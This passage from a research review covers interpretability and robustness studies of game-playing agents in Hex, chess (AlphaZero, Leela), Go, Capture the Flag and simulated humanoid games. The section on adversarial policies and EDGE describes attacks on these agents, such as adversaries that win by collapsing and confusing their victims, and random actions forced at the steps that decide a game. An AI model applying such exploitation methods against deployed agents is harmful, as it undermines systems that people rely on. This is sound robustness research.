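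The researchers generated 2,500 boards for each of nine patterns, with the pattern present in some and its pieces scattered in the others, and trained probes to tell them apart. For a stricter control, adapted from research on language models, they rearranged the cells' contents in the same way on every board and trained new probes on the network's activations for the scrambled boards. These boards contain the same information as the originals, but the patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. The difference between the two probes' accuracy is called selectivity. The control mattered for ladders, which run along the edge of the board. Probes detected them easily, but did almost as well on scrambled boards, perhaps because ladders have few possible positions.

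The behavioural tests used 100 boards per pattern, on which the agent wins if it completes the pattern and loses otherwise. By the end of training, the agent passed these tests for all the patterns that help a player connect. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whoever fills them, and still filled one in a quarter of those tests. Probes for dead cells were also less accurate. But a wasted move doesn't change the result if the game is already decided, so training did little to discourage it. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that the agent would misjudge a dead cell when it mattered.

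During training, the agent began to pass behavioural tests before probes could read the patterns any better from its network. The agent with search also improved before the network alone did. Even knowledge of which cells are adjacent, which the network has to learn, appeared only after the first improvements in play. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search found the patterns by calculation and that the network learned them later, as it trained to imitate the search.

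They dated each improvement by when a score first rose 5 percent above its starting level. A 5 percent rise in tests passed is not obviously comparable to a 5 percent rise in probe accuracy, so the exact order is uncertain. But the explanation fits how AlphaZero trains, and it means a failed probe gives little evidence about what a program with search can do.

The study didn't check whether the agent made mistakes on the same boards that its probes misclassified, so the two kinds of test could agree on average for unrelated reasons. A simpler strategy, blocking a chain that is about to win, also solves all the winning tests, so passing them may not require recognising the particular pattern.

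### Finding concepts without labels

Probes can find only concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and humans lack. They released an earlier version as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

The researchers started with positions from AlphaZero's games where two late versions of the network preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one should score about 61 percent against the weaker. Choosing these positions favours concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training.

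From each position they ran AlphaZero's search and compared the line of play it chose with a line it rejected. At depth t, the network has activations z⁺ₜ for the chosen line and z⁻ₜ for the rejected one. The method looks for a direction in activation space, v, that separates them:

minimise the sum of the absolute values of v, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every depth t

Suppose there were only two activations, with values (3, 1) and then (4, 1) along the chosen line and (1, 2) and then (2, 3) along the rejected one. The differences are (2, −1) and (2, −2). If v must score the chosen line higher by at least 1 each time, the smallest solution is v = (0.5, 0), which gives the second activation no weight. Some minimum margin is necessary because a v of all zeros would otherwise satisfy every inequality.

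This is a convex optimisation problem, so a standard solver can find the best answer. Reversing the inequality covers plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. The researchers skipped pairs of lines that the search rated about equally and added comparisons with rejected lines that branch off later.

Some vector v almost always satisfies the inequalities, because there are 16,384 activations and only a few moves to compare. Finding one is therefore not evidence of a concept. The vector might describe only a single position, and most of the work goes into discarding such vectors.

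The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. For each vector, the researchers collected other positions, called prototypes, in which it also separates the chosen line from a rejected one. They selected an early AlphaZero checkpoint that agreed with the final network's top move on fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. They trained it to imitate the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained the same checkpoint on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

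Students learned the surviving concepts faster from prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student matched the final network's moves as often as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. But students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions, so part of the benefit may come from prototypes being good training positions in general, whether or not they share one concept.

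The second filter tested novelty. The researchers fed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They kept a concept only if, for every number of directions compared, those from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector better than the same number from human games. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2 percent of the original candidates passed both filters.

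The researchers had chosen which layers to search by a related comparison, counting the independent directions spanned by activations from AlphaZero's games and from human games. At layer 19, the counts were 8,269 for AlphaZero and 7,857 for humans, a difference of about 5 percent. This comparison only reflects what appears in games. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get to play it, and the filter would still count it as new.

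### Four grandmasters

The four participants rank in the top 0.004 percent of internationally rated players, and all have held world championship titles. Each was given a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they chose a continuation for each puzzle. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, but without a label or explanation of the concept. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

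| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5. Black pushes a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. This seemingly pointless detour weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn to h6. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept at first and two of four after the lesson.

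Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32, which puts the average gain at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still some evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the published standard error suggests.

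The bigger problem is that the study had no control group. None of the grandmasters studied random positions from AlphaZero's games in the second phase, although the student networks had that control. The grandmasters may have learned the specific concepts, or they may have learned only that the answer tends to be a quiet, odd-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think that players at this level look for such moves anyway. Chance differences in difficulty could also explain part of the gain, especially for the participant who began with no correct answers and improved the most. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it is hard to claim more from four people and 103 answers.

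### Using concepts to check a strategy

A concept like the one in the bishop puzzle could help a tester predict when a plan should fail. If the queen sacrifice depends on the pawn at h6, the tester can move the pawn back to h7 in that position and similar ones, and check whether the program still sacrifices its queen. Wang and colleagues used the same kind of paired positions for KataGo's rings, but they already had an exploiter's games to help them choose what to test. Prototypes could supply test positions without an exploiter.

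The vector alone wouldn't be enough for this, since the critical detail in the bishop puzzle came from human analysis of the variations. Schut and colleagues also admit that the idea shared by a concept's prototypes is not always clear. Nobody knows what share of AlphaZero's decisions the 13 concepts account for, and a policy can play soundly wherever they apply but still lose badly in other positions.

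The method would also tend to overlook faults, because at each step it assumes AlphaZero is correct, treating the chosen line as the good example and the rejected line as the bad one. If the same procedure were run on KataGo in a ring position, the line that leaves the danger unanswered would count as the good example, and a student network would learn to copy the mistake and pass the teaching test. The choice of starting positions makes this worse, since the method selects positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagree, and a fault they share would not make them disagree. AlphaZero's play can't be assumed correct either, since Timbers and colleagues' exploiter usually beat it in Go.

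The optimisation doesn't depend on that assumption. A tester with an exploiter could use the moves that would have saved the game as good examples and the program's actual moves as bad ones, then look for a direction in the activations that separates the two across many lost games. With so many activations, some direction would almost certainly fit, so the tester would have to check it on lost games left out of the search. If it also separated the moves in those games, it could help the tester find other positions with the same fault before an opponent did.

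## Leela Chess Zero, where a correct calculation is overruled inside the network

McGrath and colleagues' probes did not show whether AlphaZero uses chess concepts to choose its moves. This is easier to test in Leela Chess Zero, because anyone can download its networks and change their activations as they run. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) found that one of these networks uses information about later moves in a line when it picks the first. Other researchers then found thousands of puzzles in which the same network ranks the winning move first partway through its layers but outputs a different move.

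### One token per square

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and about 95 million parameters. It represents each of the 64 squares by a token, a list of 768 numbers that each layer updates. In every layer, 24 attention heads first move information between squares, and a feed-forward step then processes each square separately. Each attention head uses a 64 × 64 table of weights that set how much information one square takes from another.

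After the last layer, a policy head scores each legal move by combining the tokens of its starting and ending squares, then turns the scores into probabilities. A separate value head estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

As in AlphaZero, the policy learns to match the search's visit shares, and nobody trains it to solve puzzles.

### Evidence that the network looks ahead

In one puzzle, Black gives up a knight on g3 with check, White's h-pawn captures it, and Black's rook mates on h6. Jenner and colleagues asked whether the network's choice of the first move, the knight sacrifice, depends on anything it has computed about the third, the rook's mating move.

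Each puzzle had a single best line of at least three moves. A weaker network had to give the winning move a probability below 5 percent, so that the puzzle was hard to solve by simple pattern-matching. It also had to give the opponent's reply a probability above 70 percent, so that the line was close to forced.

Their first test was activation patching. They altered the board slightly, for example by removing a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They ran the network on both boards, then ran it again on the original while replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered board. They measured how much this lowered the log-odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. In the knight puzzle, h6 starts empty. If replacing its activations makes the sacrifice less likely, the network's choice depends on information stored at h6. Jenner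 and colleagues found unusually large effects at the third move's destination square in the middle and later layers.

The second test concerned how this information reaches the first move. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In the knight puzzle, a single entry in the head's table controls how much g3 draws on h6. Setting that entry to zero had a disproportionately large effect on the log-odds of the winning move.

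For the third test they trained bilinear probes, which score a pair of squares by

zₐᵀ W z_b

where zₐ and z_b are the two squares' activations and training chooses the matrix W. One probe starts from the first move's destination and predicts where the third move ends. Another then predicts where that move starts. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the three tests and found that probes could identify the third move in up to 90 percent of the puzzles the network solves.

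Patching and cutting attention, unlike probing, show that the network uses this information, but not that it has a general procedure for calculating. A network that had memorised thousands of mating patterns might also depend on h6 in this position.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted the puzzles by which moves end on the same square. L12H12 matters most in puzzles like the knight sacrifice, where the opponent captures on the first move's destination and the third move goes elsewhere. Patching this head in those puzzles lowered the log-odds by 0.73, a larger drop than for any other head or type of three-move puzzle. When all three moves end on one square, two heads in layer 11 matter more than L12H12. When the opponent's reply goes to a different square from the first move, no single head matters much.

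Cruz also tested longer lines. The fifth move's destination affects the choice of the first move in most types of puzzle, strongly in some and barely in others. Probes could still extract a little information about the seventh move, which is the player's fourth. L12H12 seems to help with these later moves too. Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but the replies had no significant direct effect when they did not share a destination square with another move. This is odd if the network works through a line move by move. Cruz suggests that the network may use the replies indirectly, in a way that patching misses.

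In 609 puzzles chosen to study alternative moves, damaging the squares that matter to one line often led the network to choose the other, so it seems to compute something about more than one line. Cruz sees signs of a shared mechanism in how the third, fifth and seventh moves behave, but several specialised mechanisms would explain the differences between puzzle types at least as well as a general one.

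### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues wanted to know which move the network would play if it stopped early. They took the activations after a given layer, set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the later steps that rescale activations, and fed the result to the policy head. This technique, called the logit lens, requires no extra training. A decoder trained to reproduce the network's final output would tend to hide the disagreements they were looking for.

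The policy head was trained only on the last layer's activations, so its outputs could be meaningless when it is applied to earlier layers. To check this, the researchers entered the policy from each layer in a tournament. The table gives each policy's rating and its results on one puzzle, in which the winning move sacrifices a rook by capturing on g4 with check.

| Policy read after | Tournament rating | Probability of the rook sacrifice |
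|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | 0.4% |
| Layer 4 | 908 | 71.7% |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 88.0% |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 86.9% |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 61.0% |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 2268 | 12.1% |

The steady rise in rating suggests that the readings are meaningful. It also rules out removing the last layer as a simple repair. That layer discards the sacrifice, but it adds about 600 rating points overall, so the network would be much weaker without it.

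The readings do not converge smoothly on the final answer. In the knight puzzle, the policy first favours queen moves, then captures. By layer 9 the leading move is a queen check that loses the queen for nothing, and at layer 12 it is the rook move to h6. The final policy gives the knight sacrifice a probability of 87.5 percent. In the correct line, the rook move gives mate only after the sacrifice, so the layer 12 reading may reflect the look-ahead itself.

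### The lost puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues applied Jenner's filters to about 900,000 puzzles, then selected those in which the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves more than 50 percent probability once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 lost puzzles. The network solved another 23,601 that passed Jenner's filters. They found the same kind of loss in every other Leela network they examined, including smaller ones.

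In the rook puzzle, the final output ranks two other rook moves above the sacrifice. Stockfish evaluates the sacrifice as winning by about six pawns and the two alternatives as roughly level. The puzzle is typical of the lost puzzles, 87.3 percent of which require a sacrifice. In 68.3 percent, the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

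A move can rank first at an early layer without any calculation. In another lost puzzle, the winning queen sacrifice is also a capture, and it already has 63 percent probability after layer 0, where the policy generally favours captures. If a puzzle counts as solved whenever any layer ranks the right move first, each layer adds another opportunity for that to happen by chance.

The researchers therefore repeated the look-ahead tests on the lost puzzles. Patching and attention showed the same patterns as in solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. In 61.6 percent of cases, cutting the one entry in L12H12 had a bigger effect than cutting the other 4,095. In one example, cutting that entry lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. Probes identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy.

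The researchers found look-ahead, by their criterion, in 85.9 percent of the 5,597 lost puzzles suitable for patching. They then tested the 2,068 of these in which the winning move still led after layer 13. Cutting the entry in L12H12 removed the winning move from the top in 29.9 percent of them, compared with 9.8 percent when they cut all the head's other entries. Also cutting an entry in a second head, which partly backs up the first, raised the figure to 44.4 percent.

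These are lower bounds, because the information may also travel by other routes. They show that look-ahead often supports the correct move until late in the network, but not that look-ahead found the solution in all 8,648 puzzles. In some puzzles, the correct move may have led at an earlier layer only because it was a check or capture.

In 63.4 percent of the lost puzzles, the winning move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so the final feed-forward step must be displacing it.

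### A shift towards safe moves

To find out what changes in the late layers, Sandmann and colleagues used the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation that McGrath and colleagues had used as concepts. They measured how much a layer's policy would be expected to change each term:

Δc = sum over legal moves m of π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and c is a term such as king safety. Suppose the layer gives one move a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. If the first improves the player's king safety by 20 points and the second reduces it by 10, Δc is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

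Across 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This is only a correlation, so the researchers tested it by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the network's activations. For each concept and layer, they calculated the direction that would most increase the final policy's Δc, averaging over ordinary positions rather than puzzles. They chose the steering strength on half of a general set of 10,000 puzzles and measured its effect on the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits.

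The researchers got the best result by changing layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. On the full set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7 percent of the 8,648 lost puzzles, none of which the researchers had used to choose it. Changing the layer in random directions had much less effect.

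The steering also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Based on the published percentages, these made up roughly 45 percent of the 519 newly solved puzzles. In those cases, the steering could not have recovered a correct answer from an earlier layer, because there was none. It may have made the network more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because so many of them reward a sacrifice. The same steering could worsen play in ordinary positions, where a quiet move is usually right.

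Steering with some other Stockfish terms also helped, though less. The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the lost puzzles, but it doesn't show how the last layer produces that preference or how many losses have another cause. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain the mechanism precisely, and that Stockfish's terms may not match what the network computes.

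### What search repairs

The policy learns to imitate search, so its errors in these puzzles could come from errors in the search. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on every lost puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1 percent of its visits to the winning move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the training target would have been almost entirely correct. More likely, the network learned a preference that works in most training positions and applied it where it fails.

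In 77.5 percent of the lost puzzles, the policy after layer 13 was closer to the training target than the final policy was. This figure is high partly because the researchers selected puzzles where the final output was wrong and an earlier layer was right. It is therefore weaker evidence against the last layer than it seems, and the last layer does help on solved puzzles.

The complete program runs an AlphaZero-style search before each move. The search gives moves with few visits a bonus proportional to P, the policy's probability for the move, so a low P delays a move but cannot exclude it. In the rook puzzle, the sacrifice has a P of 0.12 against 0.40 for the leading move, so its initial bonus is less than a third as large. When the search tries the sacrifice, the value head gives the resulting position a 97.9 percent chance of winning, and later visits concentrate there.

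Before the move, the value head estimates only a 4.5 percent chance of winning this position. Across the lost puzzles, its average estimate is 21.6 percent before the winning move and 75.6 percent after it. The network ranks the right move first at an intermediate layer, but its overall evaluation doesn't yet reflect the win, so it is too strong to say that the network solved the puzzle and then discarded the answer.

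With enough search, the program still solves the lost puzzles, but it needs more search with the final policy than with the policy from layer 13. On solved puzzles, the final policy reduces the search needed.

Search can correct a poor choice of move when it soon reaches positions that the network evaluates accurately. In the puzzles Leela's policy gets wrong, the value head is usually right one move later. With KataGo's rings, the value estimate often stayed wrong until just before the capture, so search helped much less.

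The bare network and the complete program therefore need to be evaluated separately. The network alone misses many forced wins, including mates in two. The program finds them if it has enough time, but when limited to one position it plays the policy's top move. A program such as DeepNash, which plays without search, would be unable to correct a similar fault this way. The puzzles also don't show how exploitable either version is, because they don't test whether an opponent could steer Leela into such positions.

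### Tracing a larger network with sparse features

Jenner's tests start from a specific guess about which squares should matter. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to trace a network's computation without choosing a mechanism in advance. They studied BT4, a larger Leela network that also has 15 layers. Without search, it solves 99.6 percent of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7 percent of mate-in-five puzzles.

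A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so Lin and colleagues trained simpler replacements for each layer. A transcoder approximates the feed-forward step by adding a few items from a dictionary of 16,384 features. A second module, Lorsa, approximates the attention step with 16,384 simplified heads, each passing a single number between squares. At most 30 features and 30 heads can be active on a square at once, which makes it more likely that each has a recognisable meaning.

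To trace a candidate move, the researchers remove each active feature in turn and record how the move's probability changes. They keep the features with the largest effects and connect two features if removing one substantially changes the other. This produces a graph linking the pieces on the board to the move. The researchers group related features by hand to make the graph readable.

Such a graph leaves out anything the features miss. Every replacement explains more than 60 percent of the variance in the output of the step it imitates, so some may miss nearly 40 percent. The attention replacements do worst in the middle layers. Lin and colleagues report these results layer by layer, but they do not report how well the network would work if the replacements did all its computation. Their experiments keep the original network running and use the features only to decide what to change, which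 prevents errors from accumulating.

The feature labels also vary in accuracy. Lin and colleagues wrote explicit rules for 21 of roughly 490,000 features and measured how well each rule fits. The feature for the player's own pawns fits its rule perfectly. A feature labelled as a checkmate threat from the opponent's queen fits its rule in 67 percent of its activations, but it is active in only 10 percent of the cases the rule describes. Three chess players rated the consistency of the transcoder features at 4.15 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.05 for ordinary neurons. Many features remain hard to interpret, and language models could not label them reliably.

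In the main case study, White's queen can mate immediately by capturing on h7. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8 percent and prefers a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8 percent. The table shows how changing the board or the network affected the mating move.

| Change | Probability of the mate |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Cut the links from White's bishop on d3 to h7 in three features | 23.4% |
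| Subtract those three features at double strength | 0.7% |
| Copy the feature for the black rook's protection onto h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |
| Switch off the feature that detects a pawn on g2 | 90.6% |

The bishop protects the queen on h7, and the black rook does not defend that square, so the second and fourth changes have the effects a chess player would expect. The drop to 0.7 percent is harder to interpret, because subtracting a feature at double strength does more than remove it and may produce unrealistic activations.

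The g2 pawn has no obvious bearing on the mate, yet its presence keeps the network from choosing it. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the network overvaluing defence. In their account, when the pawn is in place, the network treats White's queen and king as secure and continues cautiously. But the intermediate steps they propose account for little of the effect. Switching off the pawn feature raised the mate's probability by 62 percentage points, while steering the queen-exchange feature, which supposedly links the pawn to the mate, raised it by only 3.6. Another intervention on the proposed chain lowered the probability of the pawn capture by about three points.

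The trace identifies an input on which the mistake depends, but removing the pawn from the board shows the same dependence without using any features. The result also resembles the lost puzzles less than it first appears. Lin and colleagues call the preferred pawn move conservative, but it is a capture with check. In lost puzzles, Leela usually replaces the winning move with a quiet one.

Traces of different moves have little in common. Lin and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. The two sets shared on average 7 percent of their combined features, and under 2 percent when the network strongly preferred one move. This fits Cruz's evidence that the network computes several lines. The low overlap also means that explaining why one move scores well reveals little about why a better move scores lower.

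### From a circuit to behaviour

The network doesn't play the winning move in the lost puzzles, even though the look-ahead mechanism is active in most of those the researchers could test. Someone who had found only that mechanism would probably have expected the winning move. Knowing the mechanism does let us predict that cutting the entry in L12H12 will usually make the winning move less likely. To predict which move the network will play, we would also need to know everything else that contributes to the output, especially the last feed-forward step, which no one has yet explained in detail.

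A circuit's location may also vary. Maia-3 is a chess network that imitates human players at a chosen rating. Litman (2026) found in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* that raising this rating shifts the attention computation behind a move into deeper layers, even though the weights stay the same.

A fair test of a circuit would use its activity to predict whether the network will play the winning move in new positions. The prediction should also beat one based on simple facts that a tester can see without looking inside the network, such as whether the puzzle involves a sacrifice. In the general puzzle set, 57 percent of lost puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26 percent of solved ones. Combined with the steering results, this implies that, among puzzles the network solves at some layer, it loses about 10 percent of those with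 a sacrifice and about 3 percent of those without.

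## Team and contact games, where agents must be explained together

In chess, both players see the whole position, so an explanation of a move can be mostly about the board. In team games and contact sports, the right action also depends on what other agents are about to do, which an agent usually has to guess. The same is true in Kuhn poker, where whether to call a bet with the queen depends on how often the opponent bluffs. The explanation "it called because this opponent bluffs often enough" can be true against one opponent and false against the next, even when the cards and the call are the same.

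Good play may also be deliberately random. A player at equilibrium bluffs with only some of their jacks, and there is no reason why they bet one jack and not another. Only the frequency of bluffing can be explained, by how the other player could respond.

An agent's partners and opponents shape what it learns. Lanctot and colleagues showed that agents can overfit to the agents they trained with and fail against new ones. An explanation based only on games with familiar agents could also fail when the agent plays with new ones.

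### What Capture the Flag agents represent

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them back to the opponents' base. The agents saw only the pixels on their screens and the game points. Thirty of them trained together for about 450,000 games, with changing teammates, opponents and maps. In a tournament, pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans.

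The researchers then wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments in the recent past, present and near future. They used linear probes to predict these 200 answers from the agent's memory, three years before McGrath and colleagues used such probes on AlphaZero. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91 percent, compared with 70 percent for an agent trained by plain self-play. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" situation above a random "no" situation, so guessing would score 50 percent.

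Some yes-or-no questions about the game could be answered from a single unit of the network. Jaderberg and colleagues called a unit selective if comparing its activation with one threshold gave the right answer in over 97 percent of 450,000 steps. They found four such units, including one that is active when the agent's teammate holds the flag. Early in training, this information was spread over many units. The 97 percent requirement is less demanding for rare events. If a teammate held the flag only 3 percent of the time, always answering "no" would be right 97 percent of the time.

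To study behaviour, the researchers cut games into two-second pieces, described each step by 56 facts such as who was visible, and had an algorithm sort the pieces into 32 clusters. Some clusters matched tactics that human players use, such as waiting in the opponents' base for their flag to reappear. Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. The agent's play most resembled human play after 200,000 games, less than halfway through training, as measured by how often each cluster occurred.

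The selective units and the clusters were both found in games against the same medium-strength scripted bots, so they may partly reflect how the agents respond to those bots. Both are also correlations. To test whether the agent uses the unit that responds when its teammate has the flag, researchers could switch that unit off and check whether this changes how the agent plays in those situations.

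Two professional games testers learned to beat the agents on one complex map by watching them play. They studied the agents' preferred routes, drew maps, and coordinated their own attacks to avoid those routes. After six hours they were winning consistently. Their explanation of the agents' behaviour let them exploit it only on the map they had studied. When every game had a new map, they won 25 percent of games and drew 6.3 percent.

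### Winning by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, published several years before the attack on KataGo, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) found opponents that win without playing the game in any normal sense. These opponents beat simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. In one of the games, You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker and cross a finish line.

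The adversary trained with PPO against a frozen victim and was rewarded only for winning. It needed no access to the victim's weights or activations. Training took 20 million time steps, less than 3 percent of the victim's training, and ran in about eight hours on four processor cores.

The ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47 percent of games, while the adversary did so in 86 percent without ever standing up. The adversary drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, replacing the ordinary blocker with the adversary raised the blocking side's average payoff by 0.78 per game, so the exploitability of the original pair is at least 0.39.

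The attack's success varied with the victim and the type of robot. In sumo, a robot that falls loses, so the adversary kneels in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88 percent of games, but the adversary won only 62 and 45 percent of games against two others, less often than ordinary opponents did. It also did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues think this is because the adversary controls fewer of the numbers that its victim observes, though a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple.

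One experiment tested whether the adversary was physically obstructing the runner or confusing it. The runner always saw the adversary in a typical starting position, wherever the adversary really was.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blindfolded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner needs to see an ordinary blocker, but seeing the adversary is what makes it lose.

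The researchers also recorded the victim's activations in games against an ordinary opponent and fitted a statistical model of their usual range. The adversary pushed the activations further outside that range than any other opponent did. But an opponent that moved at random pushed them almost as far, and it won less than 1 percent of games in You Shall Not Pass, so unusual activations alone don't explain why the runner falls. They would also be an unreliable way to detect an adversary, because in humanoid sumo, ordinary opponents from other training runs produced activations as unusual as the random one did.

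Further training against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87 to about 10 percent, but the runner lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents largely avoided this, though the ordinary blocker still won 57 percent of games, up from 48. New adversaries then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original. These new adversaries win differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues think this shows that the retraining protects against confusion, and suggest scaling it up. However, nine rounds of a similar defence later failed to protect KataGo, so the change of tactics is weak evidence that scaling up would work.

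*Keep on Going* (2025), on training humanoid robots against a learned attacker, warns that an attacker rewarded only for the robot's losses may stop improving, which leaves the robot robust only to weak attacks. The method therefore also rewards the attacker for causing safety failures.

### Finding the moments that decide a game

Hiding the opponent for a whole game shows that the runner's view of the opponent matters, but not when. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for finding the time steps that decide a game, using only records of the states, the agent's actions and the final results.

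EDGE trains a separate model to predict each result. A recurrent network, which processes a game step by step, summarises every step and the game as a whole. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar inputs similar outputs, then assigns each step t a value fₜ, based on how similar the steps are and how similar the games are. The predicted result is a weighted sum:

y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise

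The steps with the largest weights count as the most important. The weights are the same for every game, so the basic explanation is something like "step 40 tends to matter". That makes sense if games start alike and follow a similar schedule. To explain a particular game, one can add the steps that correlate strongly with the important ones.

Guo and colleagues checked these explanations by replaying each game up to the longest unbroken run of important steps, replacing the agent's actions there with random ones, and letting the agent finish the game. The score is

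log(share of the game replaced) − log(change in the result as a share of the maximum)

A lower score is better. If replacing 5 percent of a game changes the result by half the maximum, the score is ln 0.05 − ln 0.5, or about −2.3. If the same change requires replacing half the game, the score is 0. EDGE scored better than four other explanation methods in Pong and two of the robot games.

They then put the explanations to use in three ways. The table shows the resulting change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points.

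| Use | Game | EDGE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Pong | −65.5 | −30.3 |
| Attack | You Shall Not Pass | −35.1 | −33.9 |
| Attack | Kick and Defend | −43.5 | −41.2 |
| Patch | Pong | +2.8 | +1.9 |
| Patch | You Shall Not Pass | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Patch | Kick and Defend | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Blindfold | You Shall Not Pass | +35.3 | +25.4 |

For the attack, the researchers found the 30 steps that mattered most across 2,000 won games, then forced the agent to act at random at those steps in new games. An opponent can't control the agent's actions, so the resulting losses are not a lower bound on exploitability. The losses do suggest that EDGE found important steps, most clearly in Pong. In the two robot games, EDGE's lead over the next-best method is smaller than the variation between runs. Forcing random actions at 30 randomly chosen steps would show how much the losses depend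 on the choice of steps.

To build the patch, the researchers replayed each lost game ten times with random actions at five consecutive important steps. If the agent won a replay, they stored those states and actions in a table, which the patched agent follows whenever it reaches a nearly identical state. The gains are small, as one would expect from a patch that covers only near-repeats of earlier losses. A new opponent would probably lead the agent into states that the table doesn't contain.

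The blindfold test used an adversary trained by Gleave and colleagues' method. In games the runner lost, the most important steps were those where the adversary was deliberately falling. Hiding the adversary only at those steps raised the runner's win rate by 35 percentage points. In the earlier experiment, hiding it throughout raised the win rate from 14 to 99 percent, but made the runner much worse against an ordinary blocker. Hiding the adversary only briefly might avoid most of that decline, though an adversary that learned to fall at a different time could defeat this defense.

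Researchers still use and extend this approach. *PolicyGuard* (2026) reuses EDGE's model in a defence against backdoors, hidden triggers that make an agent misbehave. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method that picks out the actions that contributed most to an outcome the user names, such as the agent's failure. With both EDGE and this method, the person reading the explanation must still work out why the agent took those actions.

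### Policies that must name what they see

A concept-bottleneck policy builds part of the explanation into the network. It first predicts a set of named concepts, then chooses its action from those predictions. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) gives the training loss as

L = L_RL + λ L_C

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, L_C measures the errors in the predicted concepts, and λ sets how much those errors count. If a prediction is wrong, an expert can overwrite it, and the rest of the network acts on the corrected value.

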